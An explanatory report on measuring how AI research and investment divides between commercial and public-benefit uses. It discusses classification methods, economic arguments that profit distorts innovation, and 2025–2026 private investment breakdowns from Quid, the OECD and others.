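# How AI research and deployment effort is split between commercial and public-benefit uses

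## What does it mean to split AI effort into commercial and public-benefit uses?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which used to need human judgement, such as reading a medical scan or drafting a letter. AI effort is the money, labour and computing power that companies, governments, universities and charities put into developing and using it. Nobody has directly measured how much of this effort serves the public and how much serves profit. Researchers rely on partial records, such as investment deals, government awards, papers, patents, job postings and logs of what people do with AI products. Estimates based on these records differ, partly because each record covers a different part of the effort and partly because the people who compile them define "public benefit" differently.

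Commercial use is work that people do expecting to sell the result at a profit. Public-benefit use is work that people do to benefit others who do not pay for it. A single project can fit both definitions or neither, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring the split.

### Inputs, traces and use

For a program that looks for tumours in scans, the engineers' salaries and the computer time that went into it are inputs. If the team writes a paper or files a patent, those are traces, which show that effort took place but are a poor guide to how much. A radiologist running the program on a patient's scan counts as use.

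Counting papers makes AI look more academic than counting dollars would, because a company can spend heavily on research and publish little of it. Companies generally publish fewer papers than universities do, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), and Google's laboratory DeepMind may be holding work back for competitive reasons. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies own a growing share of the machines that train and run AI, and that they are often less open about their research. Outsiders may therefore see the least of the work that uses the most computing power.

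Funding figures also need careful reading, because they can refer to anything from a political plan to a completed payment. *Measuring AI investment*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the reported figures as a mixture of actual spending, soft commitments, budget allocations and multi-year political plans. For government research budgets alone, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard guide to research statistics, distinguishes seven stages between the first forecast and the final payment. A contract figure may be an obligation, which is money a government has legally committed, or a ceiling, which is the most the contract could ever pay. For example, a contract with a ceiling of $100 million might carry an obligation of $2 million.

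Statistics on research and development (R&D) also leave out most use of AI. The OECD manual limits R&D to work that seeks new knowledge or new ways to apply knowledge. A hospital that buys a finished AI tool for reading scans and uses it every day adds nothing to the R&D total, even if the tool helps many patients.

### Four measures

After choosing what to count, an analyst has to decide whether each item is commercial or public-benefit. The payer measure classifies work by whether a firm, a government or a charity funds it. This is appealing because payments usually leave a record and funders have different goals. In medicine, according to *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), public funders have a mandate to improve the welfare of the general population, while private funders focus more on commercial applications.

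The organisation that pays for AI work is not always the one that does it. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) reports who funds research and who performs it separately, as in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). A firm can fund a university laboratory, so *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) sorts papers by funder instead of by the authors' employers. But it classes 53% of papers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, as unfunded, even though someone presumably paid their authors' salaries.

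The field measure sorts work by subject or industry, such as by counting all health AI as public benefit. Researchers tend to fall back on it when better definitions fail. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, considered two alternatives for their survey of 1,176 papers. They rejected social impact because it would exclude much well-meant research that has had no tangible impact yet, and could include research whose impact does no good. They rejected non-profit status because profit-making companies contribute a lot to the area. Instead, they listed eight domains, including healthcare, agriculture and transportation, and tagged papers by keywords in the title or abstract, with some checking by hand.

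Other researchers can repeat that method, but it is imprecise. A search for health terms finds software for hospital billing as well as software for malaria clinics. The total also depends on which terms are on the list. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (2025), a study of research on language technology, bases its definition of social good on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and says that another definition could substantially change its findings.

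The purpose measure sorts work by the aim its authors or funders state, which can differ from its field. In an example from the OECD manual, a defence ministry pays for research on fuel cells that will power military equipment in remote places. The research is about energy, but the manual recommends filing it under defence because the aim is to document what the government was trying to achieve. This rule works well for projects with one purpose but is awkward for projects with several. A government may back an aircraft programme for military reasons while also hoping for export sales and civilian spin-offs, yet for international reporting it has to pick one primary objective. The measure also relies on stated aims, which are easy to claim.

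The outcome measure sorts work by who ultimately benefits from it. Most people want to know this, but hardly anyone collects the data. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) observes that many projects promoted as AI "for good" are never checked for their actual effects, and that "public interest" has no universally shared definition. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) notes that earlier surveys often examined whether AI could contribute to social goals, and that question is easier to answer. A full accounting would have to include consumer surplus (what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay) and spillovers (gains or harms to people outside the transaction). It would also have to wait for these effects to appear, which can take decades.

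### Five cases

Five ordinary projects, invented for illustration, show how the measures diverge.

| Project | Payer | Field | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-funded company that uses AI to find cancer drugs | Commercial: private investors | Public benefit: health | Both: returns for investors, treatment for patients | Unknown until the drug works and has a price |
| Free chatbot that a pupil uses for homework | Commercial: the company absorbs the cost | Public benefit: education | Commercial, or both if the company states a social mission | A gain if the pupil learns, a loss if he only copies |
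| Military logistics contract | Public benefit: government | Off the usual lists: defence | Both: security for the state, profit for the contractor | Depends on whether one counts only the citizens it protects or also the people it harms |
| University paper on face recognition, on a government grant | Public benefit: government | Off the usual lists: a technique, with no social field attached | Public benefit: new knowledge | Open: the method may find missing children or track protesters |
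| Charity's app for diagnosing crop disease | Public benefit: donors | Public benefit: agriculture | Public benefit: help for farmers | A gain if farmers use it and the diagnoses are right |

Three of the five projects count as public benefit when classified by who pays for them: the logistics contract, the university paper and the crop app. Three also count when classified by field, but these are the cancer company, the chatbot and the crop app. The two measures agree only about the crop app, which an analyst who saw only the totals would miss. Classifying by purpose gives a total between two and five, depending on how mixed motives are treated. Nobody can classify the projects by outcome when the work begins, because the outcomes aren't yet known.

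Several cells also depend on a decision that could have gone the other way. A coder would file the chatbot under information and communication if they went by the company's industry, and under education only if they looked at the pupil's question. Shi and colleagues include transportation in their list of domains, so a keyword search might well pick up the military contract. Their agriculture domain covers crop disease control, so it would include the app even if a seed company had built it to sell pesticide. Apart from these judgment calls, coders can also make plain mistakes, known as classification error.

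Under a measure based strictly on who pays, every military contract raises the public-benefit share. This is defensible, since taxpayers fund armies to protect everyone, but it is probably not what readers picture when they see "public benefit".

### Why the two sides overlap

Commercial and public-benefit uses of AI effort can overlap, so the public-benefit share isn't simply what remains after the commercial share. The public benefit corporation, a legal form available to US companies, combines the two purposes. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines it as a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. It defines a "public benefit" as a positive effect on almost any group other than stockholders in their capacity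 as stockholders, and the effect may be economic or technological as well as charitable or medical. Almost any useful product would probably meet that definition.

Two leading AI developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), use the public benefit corporation form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the company's for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the non-profit foundation that controls it. The work these companies fund is commercial when classified by who pays for it, but all of it counts as public benefit when classified by purpose, if one accepts the purposes stated in their charters.

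A public benefit charter is decent evidence that a company's founders wanted something besides money, but weak evidence about any particular product. Under the Delaware Code, the board adopts its own standards for measuring progress toward the public benefit, and the public benefit provisions give the intended beneficiaries no claim on the directors. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come if public benefit becomes costly.

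Publicly funded work can also be commercial. A government that buys research from a contractor may pay a profit margin on top of the costs, and under the OECD manual the whole payment counts as government funding for R&D. Some work is neither commercial nor for public benefit, such as a bot that a state builds to flood its critics with abuse. A careful count would record separately whether anyone expects to sell a project's result at a profit and whether anyone intends it to benefit people who will not pay, then report all four combinations.

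### Why general-purpose models resist sorting

A developer trains a general-purpose model once, at great expense, and many people then adapt it to different jobs. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines such a model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks and to fit into a variety of downstream systems. Researchers also call the largest of these foundation models, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes such a model as "itself incomplete". The same model may draft advertisements, explain fractions to a pupil and summarise a clinic's notes, and its training does not determine how much of each it will do.

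An accountant might try to split a model's training cost according to how people later use it. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and a tenth of the questions people ask it in the first year concern health or schoolwork. Then $10 million counts as public benefit. If that fraction doubles in the second year, the amount doubles too, even though the money was already spent. The result also depends on the measure, since splitting the cost by revenue instead of by number of questions would assign nothing to free homework help.

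Training is a joint cost, like the cost of a bridge that carries both lorries and ambulances. If a company would have trained exactly the same model without any pupils among its users, any share of the cost assigned to pupils is a bookkeeping convention. The OECD (2022) ran into a related problem when classifying AI systems, and its framework treats economic context as relevant mostly to specific applications and much less to generic systems. It makes sense to take the same approach here, classifying applications as commercial or public-benefit and keeping the cost of building general-purpose models separate.

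### The ideal dataset and the real ones

An ideal dataset would have one entry for each application, linked to any general-purpose model it is built on. Each entry would record the money, staff time and computing power used, who provided the funding, and who did the work. It would list the application's field and stated aims, including secondary ones. It would also record who uses the application, who pays for that use and, some years later, who gained and who lost. It would include an estimate of additionality, the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the funding.

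The OECD's 2022 framework provides a form for parts of such a record. It covers industry, breadth of deployment and effects on areas of life such as health and education. In a two-page summary, the OECD asks whether a system is "a for-profit use, non-profit use or public service". The framework also distinguishes a system's users from the people it affects. In credit scoring, for example, bank employees use the system and the result affects consumers. But the framework has no field for funder or cost, and it does not address AI in military contexts, so it could not be used to record the logistics contract.

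To assess outcomes, Züger and colleagues propose an interview-based audit. The auditor asks about a project's governance, its theory of change (the steps by which it is supposed to do good), its model and data, and its social, environmental and economic effects. The criteria include publicly justifying why AI is better than the alternatives and letting outsiders check that the system does what its makers intend. This comes closest to a usable outcome measure, but it seems impractical to carry out for every AI project in a country.

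In practice researchers have six kinds of record, which people mostly compile for other reasons.

| Source | Kind of evidence | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment records | Input: money | Private investment, meaning venture capital and private equity put into companies | What large firms spend from their own revenue; what a company does with the money |
| Government awards | Input: money | Grants and contracts, with agency, recipient, sum and often a stated aim | Secret work; often the final recipient after subcontracting; actual spending, where the record gives only a ceiling |
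| Papers | Trace | Published research, with topic, authors' employers and sometimes funder | Work that firms keep to themselves; cost; whether anyone used the result |
| Patents | Trace | Inventions that someone tried to protect, with owner and technical field | Trade secrets; inventions that people give away; whether a product followed |
| Job postings | Input: labour that employers want | Skills, employer and industry | Existing staff; posts that employers fill informally; what new hires end up doing |
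| Usage logs | Use | What people ask of one provider's product | Other providers' users; often the reason for a request; who gained afterwards |

Official surveys fill some of the gaps. For instance, *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*, from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), includes a figure for AI research that businesses perform themselves, which venture records do not capture.

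Analysts also combine sources to fill gaps, which can mislead. The OECD notes that national accounts do not yet have a standard definition of AI investment as a separate kind of asset, so the OECD and the European Commission estimate it. For research, they multiply a country's total R&D spending by coefficients derived from AI's share of patents and publications. If R&D comes to €50 billion and the coefficient is 4%, the estimate is €2 billion. Because the estimate is based partly on patents, it cannot independently confirm a trend in AI patents.

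## Why would profit steer AI away from what the public needs?

Even a perfect count of commercial and public-benefit AI effort wouldn't show whether the split is bad. Most people get their food and clothing from companies that sell at a profit, and a large commercial share of AI could serve them well too. Economists who worry about profit-driven research make two separate complaints. The first is that firms do too little research because part of the benefit goes to other people. The second is that firms choose projects that pay them well over projects that would do more good. Both complaints rely on the outcome measure, since they compare what a firm earns with what everyone gains.

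The more familiar complaint is that firms invest too little in AI research. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that firms underinvest even when they spend heavily, because the benefits spill over to people outside the firm. If underinvestment were the only problem, a subsidy for all AI research would help, and it would hardly matter which projects counted as public benefit.

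### A two-project example

Suppose a firm has $10 million and one team of engineers, enough for a single project. The team can build either a tool that helps shops target advertisements or an app that diagnoses crop disease for small farmers. The total value to everyone affected would be $40 million for the ad tool and $100 million for the app. The firm picks whichever earns it more money.

| | Ad tool | Crop app |
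|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total benefit | $40 million | $100 million |
| Firm's income if it captures 30% of either | $12 million | $30 million |
| Firm's income if it captures 50% of the ad tool and 15% of the app | $20 million | $15 million |

Suppose a firm can build either a diagnosis app for farmers, worth $100 million to society, or an advertising tool for shops, worth $40 million. If it captures 30% of the value of either project, it earns $30 million from the app and $12 million from the ad tool, so it builds the app. That is the choice society would want, even though the firm keeps only 30% of the benefit. But shops may pay well for advertising, while farmers have little money and can pass a diagnosis on to their neighbours for free. If the firm captures 50% of the ad tool's value and only 15% of the app's, it earns $20 million from the ad tool and $15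 million from the app. It then builds the ad tool, and society gets $40 million of benefit instead of $100 million.

The shares have to differ enough to reverse the ranking. In this example, the firm chooses the ad tool whenever it would capture less than 20% of the app's value. Below 10%, the app would not cover its cost, so no profit-seeking firm would build it, even with a spare team. A subsidy that halved the cost of both projects would not change the choice of a firm with one team, because the ad tool would still bring in $5 million more.

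Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, prove a general version of this. They compare what a project returns per dollar of cost to the firm and to society:

- Return to the firm = (years of monopoly × yearly profit) ÷ cost
- Return to society = (years of useful life × yearly social value) ÷ cost

They adjust both numbers of years for the chance of failure and for the lower weight people give to the distant future. Dividing the firm's return by society's gives the captured share, which is the profit-to-value ratio multiplied by the ratio of monopoly life to useful life. If two projects have the same captured share, the firm and society rank them in the same order. (This holds for returns per dollar. A firm that looked only at profit after costs could still misjudge projects of unequal size.)

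Companies can have little financial reason to do research that would benefit the public. No company would pay for a large trial of whether an exercise routine prevents heart disease, for example, because it could not charge people for using the answer. In AI, CSIS cites research on privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). Such research may help the whole industry while earning little in the short term for the company that does it.

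### How much do innovators capture?

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had captured about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that mostly put drug companies' share between 2% and 20%.

These numbers are averages, so they don't prove that markets neglect public needs. If innovators captured 3% of the value of every project, they would do too little research but still rank the projects correctly. Profit would steer them toward the wrong projects only if the share they capture varies from project to project, and an average can't show whether it does.

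Consumers also seem to receive most of the value of AI chatbots. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 people in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, and used the share who refused each amount to estimate the value of access to the average user, which rose from $98 a month to $124.50. Across 115 million adult users, the later figure gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* summarises the same study but gives 1,400 people and $112 billion for the first survey.

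The team has since raised its estimate, and Nguyen's online tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, even though the value per user fell slightly.

These totals depend heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. The median user in March 2026 would have given up a month of access for about $11.40. The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake. But the average is conservative, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and the researchers counted no value above that amount. The researchers compare the surplus with consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025. Collis calculates that consumers received about 93% of the gains in the United States in 2024.

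### Why a large surplus does not settle the direction

The survey compares having chatbots with not having them. Testing the direction of AI work would require comparing chatbots with whatever else the same engineers and computers could have produced. In the two-project example, the firm that builds the ad tool collects $20 million and leaves another $20 million of benefit to other people. A survey of those people would measure a real surplus but miss the larger benefit of the crop app, because researchers cannot ask people to give up a product that does not exist.

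The survey also leaves out people who gain or lose without using the tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis, since it omits producers' gains and side effects such as digital addiction, lost expertise or a change in the pace of scientific discovery. Some of the measured value may also reflect a wish not to fall behind others. A pupil might demand a high price for giving up a chatbot mainly because her classmates would keep theirs, and adding up such answers would overstate the class's total gain.

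Still, the surplus is good evidence that commercially funded AI benefits people other than its owners. About three-quarters of the people in the 2026 survey had no paid subscription.

### Acemoglu's case that markets distort technology

Whether profit steers research in the wrong direction depends on how the share of benefits that inventors collect differs between technologies. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) argues that these shares differ in ways economists can measure. His model has two technologies that can partly replace each other, and a fixed number of scientists who work on whichever offers more profit. A planner assigning the same scientists would also count harm to bystanders and benefits that inventors do not collect.

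Two forces pull the market away from the planner's choice. External harm, such as carbon emissions, lowers a technology's value to society without lowering its profit. A high markup (the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit) attracts inventors even if the product does no more good than a cheaper one. Acemoglu combines them in a formula for the ideal ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, divided by the ratio the market produces:

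[(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here μ is a technology's markup and τ its external harm. The exponent grows when producers can switch easily between the technologies (a high σ) and when past inventions in a field make further ones easier (a high δ). For medicine, Acemoglu estimates markups of 170% on treatments for people who are already ill and 46% on prevention. If external harm is ignored, the part in brackets is 0.50 and the exponent is about 1.2, which gives 0.43. The ideal ratio of curative to preventive technology would therefore be less than half the ratio the market delivers.

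He makes the same calculation for automation and energy:

| Field | What the market overproduces | Ideal ratio as a fraction of the market's | Estimated welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Machines that replace workers, relative to tools that help them | 0.79 to 0.82 | About 1% |
| Health | Curative technology, relative to preventive | 0.43 to 0.45 | 5% to 6% of health consumption |
| Energy | Fossil-fuel technology, relative to clean | 0.44 to 0.57 | 2% to 3% |

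The automation estimate depends on what happens to workers who lose their jobs. Acemoglu uses earlier findings that their wages fall by about 15%. If a machine replaces someone who earns $50,000 and whose next job pays $42,500, the firm saves $50,000. But $7,500 of that is the worker's loss, so the firm has a stronger reason to automate than society does.

Acemoglu calls his results suggestive and advises ample caution in reading them. His health markups come from company accounts, which do not separate the product lines of a firm that sells both prevention and cures. The energy figures count only the damage emissions do within the United States. If they included worldwide damage, almost all research on fossil-fuel technology would stop in the model.

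None of the three estimates covers AI as a field. Acemoglu has suggested elsewhere that dominant companies, and researchers' ambition to match human performance, have pushed AI too far towards automating work. In *Distorted Innovation* he leaves open whether that bias exists, so it remains a hypothesis, though an important one if companies do much of the research.

### The missing cancer trials

Budish and colleagues provide more direct evidence that firms respond to the share they can capture. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before testing on patients. A company that files just before a trial can have 17 years of protected sales if the trial takes three years, but only two if it takes 18.

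Both trial lengths come from real prostate cancer studies published in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for the three-year trial, which enrolled men whose cancer had spread. The US National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the 18-year trial, which enrolled men with early cancer. These men usually live much longer, so researchers needed more time to see whether the treatment extended their lives.

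The same pattern appears in a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Early cancer might be harder to study, so the counts alone don't show a distortion. To test this, the researchers looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, for which regulators often accept blood counts or similar measures as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials, which suggests that the wait was holding back research on other cancers.

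Society also prefers quick results, so some decline in long trials would be reasonable. The researchers therefore compared public and private funders. When five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, the number of publicly funded trials was 8.6% lower, and the drop in privately funded trials was 4.4 percentage points larger. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, essentially all had public funding. About half the registry's trials lacked sponsor information, but the researchers doubt that this explains the pattern.

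American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost an estimated 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits, a loss valued at $89 billion (95% confidence interval, $7 billion to $172 billion). This is larger than the loss caused by firms' priorities differing from society's, because faster trials would help patients even if those priorities were identical.

The study cannot separate the effect of the patent clock from that of corporate managers' impatience. The distinction matters for AI because the patent clock has less effect on a software company that can protect its product without a patent. Impatience could still turn such a company away from, say, a tutoring program whose main benefits appear when the pupils are adults.

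### Prices, planners and their mistakes

Defenders of markets reply that prices carry information about what people need, and Acemoglu's own review of the evidence supports them. When a naval blockade cut off Britain's usual cotton supply during the American Civil War, British inventors responded with a burst of patents for machines that could spin Indian cotton, without direction from a planner. Makers of air conditioners and water heaters offered more efficient models when energy prices rose. Market size also influences which drugs companies develop.

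Prices reflect need only when the people in need can pay. Acemoglu cites evidence that medical research worldwide responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Seed companies likewise breed crops to resist pests found in the United States and other Western countries. He also cites an estimate that global farm output could be about 58% higher if agricultural innovation were better suited to conditions in poorer countries.

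Governments can also choose badly. Acemoglu points to many failed attempts at "picking winners", including recent Chinese industrial subsidies that did not raise firms' productivity. Traditional research contracts from the US Defense Department have become less effective, while contracts that let firms propose their own ideas have produced more successful innovations. The best evidence for industrial policy comes from support for broad sectors, such as heavy industry in South Korea.

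Acemoglu argues that governments should correct only distortions they can measure, such as pollution or differences in markups, and leave the choice of individual projects to firms. This is sensible for carbon emissions, which have published, though disputed, estimates of the harm per tonne. It offers less guidance for AI, because nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm or benefit of a typical application. He also accepts that lobbying and corruption could undermine a well-designed policy.

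### What would a low public-benefit share prove?

If governments and charities funded 5% of AI work, companies would be choosing most of the projects, so the distortions described above could affect much of that work. The public could still benefit substantially, since chatbot users gain a great deal from work that companies fund.

It also wouldn't show that 5% is too low. A large public share doesn't guarantee that research goes toward what the public needs. In the cancer registry, about three-quarters of the trials with a known sponsor had public funding (though public sponsors may have been more likely to report it), yet very few trials were on prevention.

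Showing that the public-benefit share should rise requires comparing what the next dollar would achieve in public-benefit work and in commercial work. The current share doesn't provide that comparison. Once farmers have one good crop app, a second may add little, and an ad tool could then be a better use of a team's time.

More useful evidence would come from products that are alike except in how much of their value the maker can collect. For example, researchers could compare AI tools for two equally common diseases, where insurers pay for one tool and not the other. If many developers worked on the first disease and few on the second, that would suggest profit was steering them away from patients they could have helped.

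## Where does private investment in AI go?

Private investment (venture capital and private equity) is one of the few parts of AI effort that anyone sorts by subject. Stanford HAI puts the worldwide total for 2025 at $344.7 billion, more than double the year before. Of the money it assigns to a subject, about 11% went to companies working on health, energy or education. That percentage uses the field measure, and other defensible choices of fields would give anything from 4% to 15%.

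Stanford HAI also publishes a broader total of $581.7 billion, which people sometimes quote as AI investment. It includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions. The money spent on a takeover mostly goes to the company's former owners and may fund no new work, so the narrower figure is a better guide to effort.

### How Quid compiles the figures

The investment figures come from Quid, a company that analyses large collections of text. It holds profiles of more than 8 million companies, takes most of its investment records from the financial database Capital IQ, and fills the gaps from Crunchbase, which tracks start-ups. To find AI companies, Quid searches business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning".

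To be counted, a company must also have received more than $1.5 million in funding. (Stanford HAI gives the start date for this total as 2013 in one place and 2015 in another.) So a start-up that has raised $500,000 for a crop app doesn't appear, and neither does a charity funded by grants. The threshold probably excludes little money, since the average deal in 2025 was $66.5 million, but it could exclude many small projects that aim to help people who can't pay.

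This kind of search counts all the money raised by any company that mentions AI when it describes itself. If a maker of hospital software raises $100 million and spends a tenth of it on AI, the full $100 million goes into the total. Companies have a reason to mention AI when investors are keen on it.

Quid assigns focus areas with similar tools: keyword searches, its own language model, and an algorithm that links companies whose descriptions are worded alike. A company's focus area therefore depends heavily on how it describes itself. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026), which republishes some of Quid's figures, warns that the keywords and industry tags may misclassify some firms.

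Stanford HAI doesn't say in its appendix whether a company can be counted in several areas. A company that uses AI to design drugs could plausibly fit both pharmaceuticals and biotech. The 25 published areas add up to $309.0 billion, $35.7 billion less than total private investment, so at least that much went to companies outside all of them. If Quid counts some companies twice, the amount outside them is larger.

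A limit in Quid's software might explain part of the gap. When a search finds more than 7,000 companies, Quid maps only the 7,000 that its algorithm rates as most relevant. Stanford HAI counts 8,909 newly funded AI companies since 2013 in the United States alone, so a worldwide search would exceed the limit.

### The 2025 breakdown

| Focus area | Private investment in 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
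| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | 143.22 |
| Data management and processing | 31.58 |
| Internet of things (connected devices) | 14.63 |
| **Medical and healthcare** | 11.75 |
| **Pharmaceuticals** | 10.58 |
| Cloud computing | 10.31 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 8.42 |
| Defence | 5.30 |
| **Biotech** | 4.84 |
| **Energy management** | 4.64 |
| Marketing and digital advertising | 2.51 |
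| **Education technology** | 1.44 |
| Thirteen other areas together | 59.77 |

Most people would probably call the five areas in bold public-interest fields. Together they received $33.25 billion, or 10.8% of the $309.0 billion. The health areas (medical, pharmaceutical and biotech) make up 82% of the five-area total. Education technology received less than 0.5% of all the money that Quid sorted.

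The infrastructure category received 46% of the money. It mixes several kinds of work, and Stanford HAI advises reading it as a sign of growth in the foundations of AI, not as a precise measure of any one part. It presumably includes most general-purpose models, whose cost nobody can sensibly assign to a single field. It also includes "governance", some of which might count as public benefit if anyone could separate it out.

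Leaving that category out raises the public-interest share to 20%. That figure is reasonable for describing companies that have chosen a field. As an estimate for AI as a whole, it implicitly assumes that a fifth of infrastructure money will end up serving health, energy and education, and there is no evidence for that in investment records. Data management, cloud computing and semiconductors are also general-purpose to some degree, and leaving them out as well would raise the share to 28%.

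In the table, investors put more than four times as much into medical and healthcare AI as into marketing and digital advertising. But Quid's data leave out the ad systems that Google and Meta, two of the largest sellers of advertising, pay for out of revenue. The comparison therefore does not rule out the worry that profit draws engineers from crop apps to ad tools. Investment in crop apps is also hard to identify because the table has no category for agriculture.

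It is also hard to tell from a company's field whom it serves. Companies in the United States received $285.9 billion, or 83% of private AI investment worldwide. China came second with $12.4 billion, excluding its state guidance funds, and no African or Latin American country was among the top fifteen. American companies do sell abroad, but Acemoglu's evidence that medical research follows the diseases of rich countries is a reason to doubt that much of the health investment is aimed at poor patients.

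### Moving the boundary

Someone who accepts Quid's data and rejects the choice of five areas can get quite different results.

| Areas counted as public benefit | Total ($ billion) | Share of all listed areas | Share without infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and education only | 13.19 | 4% | 8% |
| The five areas | 33.25 | 11% | 20% |
| The five areas and defence | 38.55 | 12% | 23% |
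| The five areas, defence and cybersecurity | 46.97 | 15% | 28% |

Cybersecurity has much the same claim as defence to protect people who don't pay for it, since a hospital that keeps intruders out also protects its patients. A strict analyst might remove drug companies from the public-benefit category because they often charge high prices under patent, and energy management because it may amount to cutting a factory's electricity bill. A properly strict test would depend on whether each company's product benefits people who don't pay for it, which can't be determined from the data.

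Some investment could also have been counted twice. In the most extreme case, the medical figure would already include every dollar listed under pharmaceuticals and biotech, and the five areas would have received $17.83 billion, or 6% of the investment in all listed areas.

Under the payer measure, the public-benefit share is close to zero in every field because nearly all the money comes from investors who expect a return. It isn't exactly zero because Quid's records include some stakes that governments and other institutions hold. The near-zero share results from using investment data, so it isn't evidence of how much investors care about social problems.

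Classifying investment by company purpose gives a higher public-benefit total. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion and Anthropic raised $13 billion. Based on the companies' current charters, which bind them only loosely, those two rounds count as $53 billion of public-benefit investment, well above the $33.25 billion for all five fields.

### A second database

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts AI venture capital at $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital. It covers about 85,000 transactions in more than 33,000 AI firms since 2012, using records compiled by Preqin, a British firm that analyses capital markets. The OECD identifies AI firms from Preqin's categories and an automated keyword search of the firms' descriptions.

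In the OECD's data, IT infrastructure and hosting received the most investment, at $109.3 billion. Healthcare, drugs and biotechnology received $20 billion, which is 8% of the total, or 13% without infrastructure. In Quid's data, the three health areas make up 9% of the total, or 16% without infrastructure. The similarity gives some support to both estimates, although both databases depend on how companies describe themselves and could share the same errors.

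The OECD data also go back far enough to show a trend:

| Year | AI venture capital ($ billion) | Healthcare, drugs and biotech ($ billion) | Health share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 257.3 | About 25 | 10% |
| 2023 | 123.6 | About 12 | 10% |
| 2025 | 258.7 | 20 | 8% |

Health companies kept their share of private AI investment when the total halved after the pandemic boom, then lost some of it as investors put much more money into infrastructure. They still received about two-thirds more in 2025 than in 2023. Their share fell because investment elsewhere grew even faster, so the decline doesn't show that investors were losing interest in health.

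The two databases give very different figures for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Stanford HAI reports $170.9 billion of private investment in it for 2025, and the OECD reports $35.3 billion of venture capital. The OECD figure is smaller than OpenAI's $40 billion round, so it can't include all of that round. Classification probably explains much of the difference, since the OECD counts model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as infrastructure.

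Other providers' totals for 2025 are lower still. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) puts funding for AI companies at $226 billion, or 48% of venture funding, compared with the OECD's share of 61%. Dividing one provider's health figure by another's AI total would therefore produce a meaningless percentage.

### A few very large deals

Quid recorded 5,505 private investment deals in AI companies in 2025. Of these, 28 exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024, while 4,464 were below $50 million. According to the OECD, deals above $1 billion accounted for almost half of AI venture capital, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter. The median deal was worth $5 million.

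Investment is so concentrated that a single deal can change the public-interest share. OpenAI's $40 billion round was larger than the 2025 investment in all five public-interest areas combined. Assuming Quid classified the round as infrastructure, the 2025 share would have been 12.4% instead of 10.8% if OpenAI had raised the money a year later, even with no additional investment in health or education.

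Dollar totals reflect what a small number of very expensive companies are doing. Counting companies would give a better idea of what most founders are working on, because a tutoring start-up would count as much as OpenAI. But it would also wrongly treat a $2 million experiment and a $40 billion data-centre programme as equal effort.

### What the 2026 figures add

AI companies raised $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Crunchbase report that CryptoRank (2026) republished. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the self-driving car company Waymo together raised $186 billion of that. The quarter's total was more than the $211 billion Crunchbase counted for all of 2025, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*.

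The published quarterly totals aren't broken down into areas comparable to Quid's 25, so nobody can repeat the 11% calculation with them. They do show that the public-interest share in the first quarter was at most 22%. Reaching that share would have required every AI company outside the four, which together received $53 billion, to work on health, energy or education, so the real share must have been far lower.

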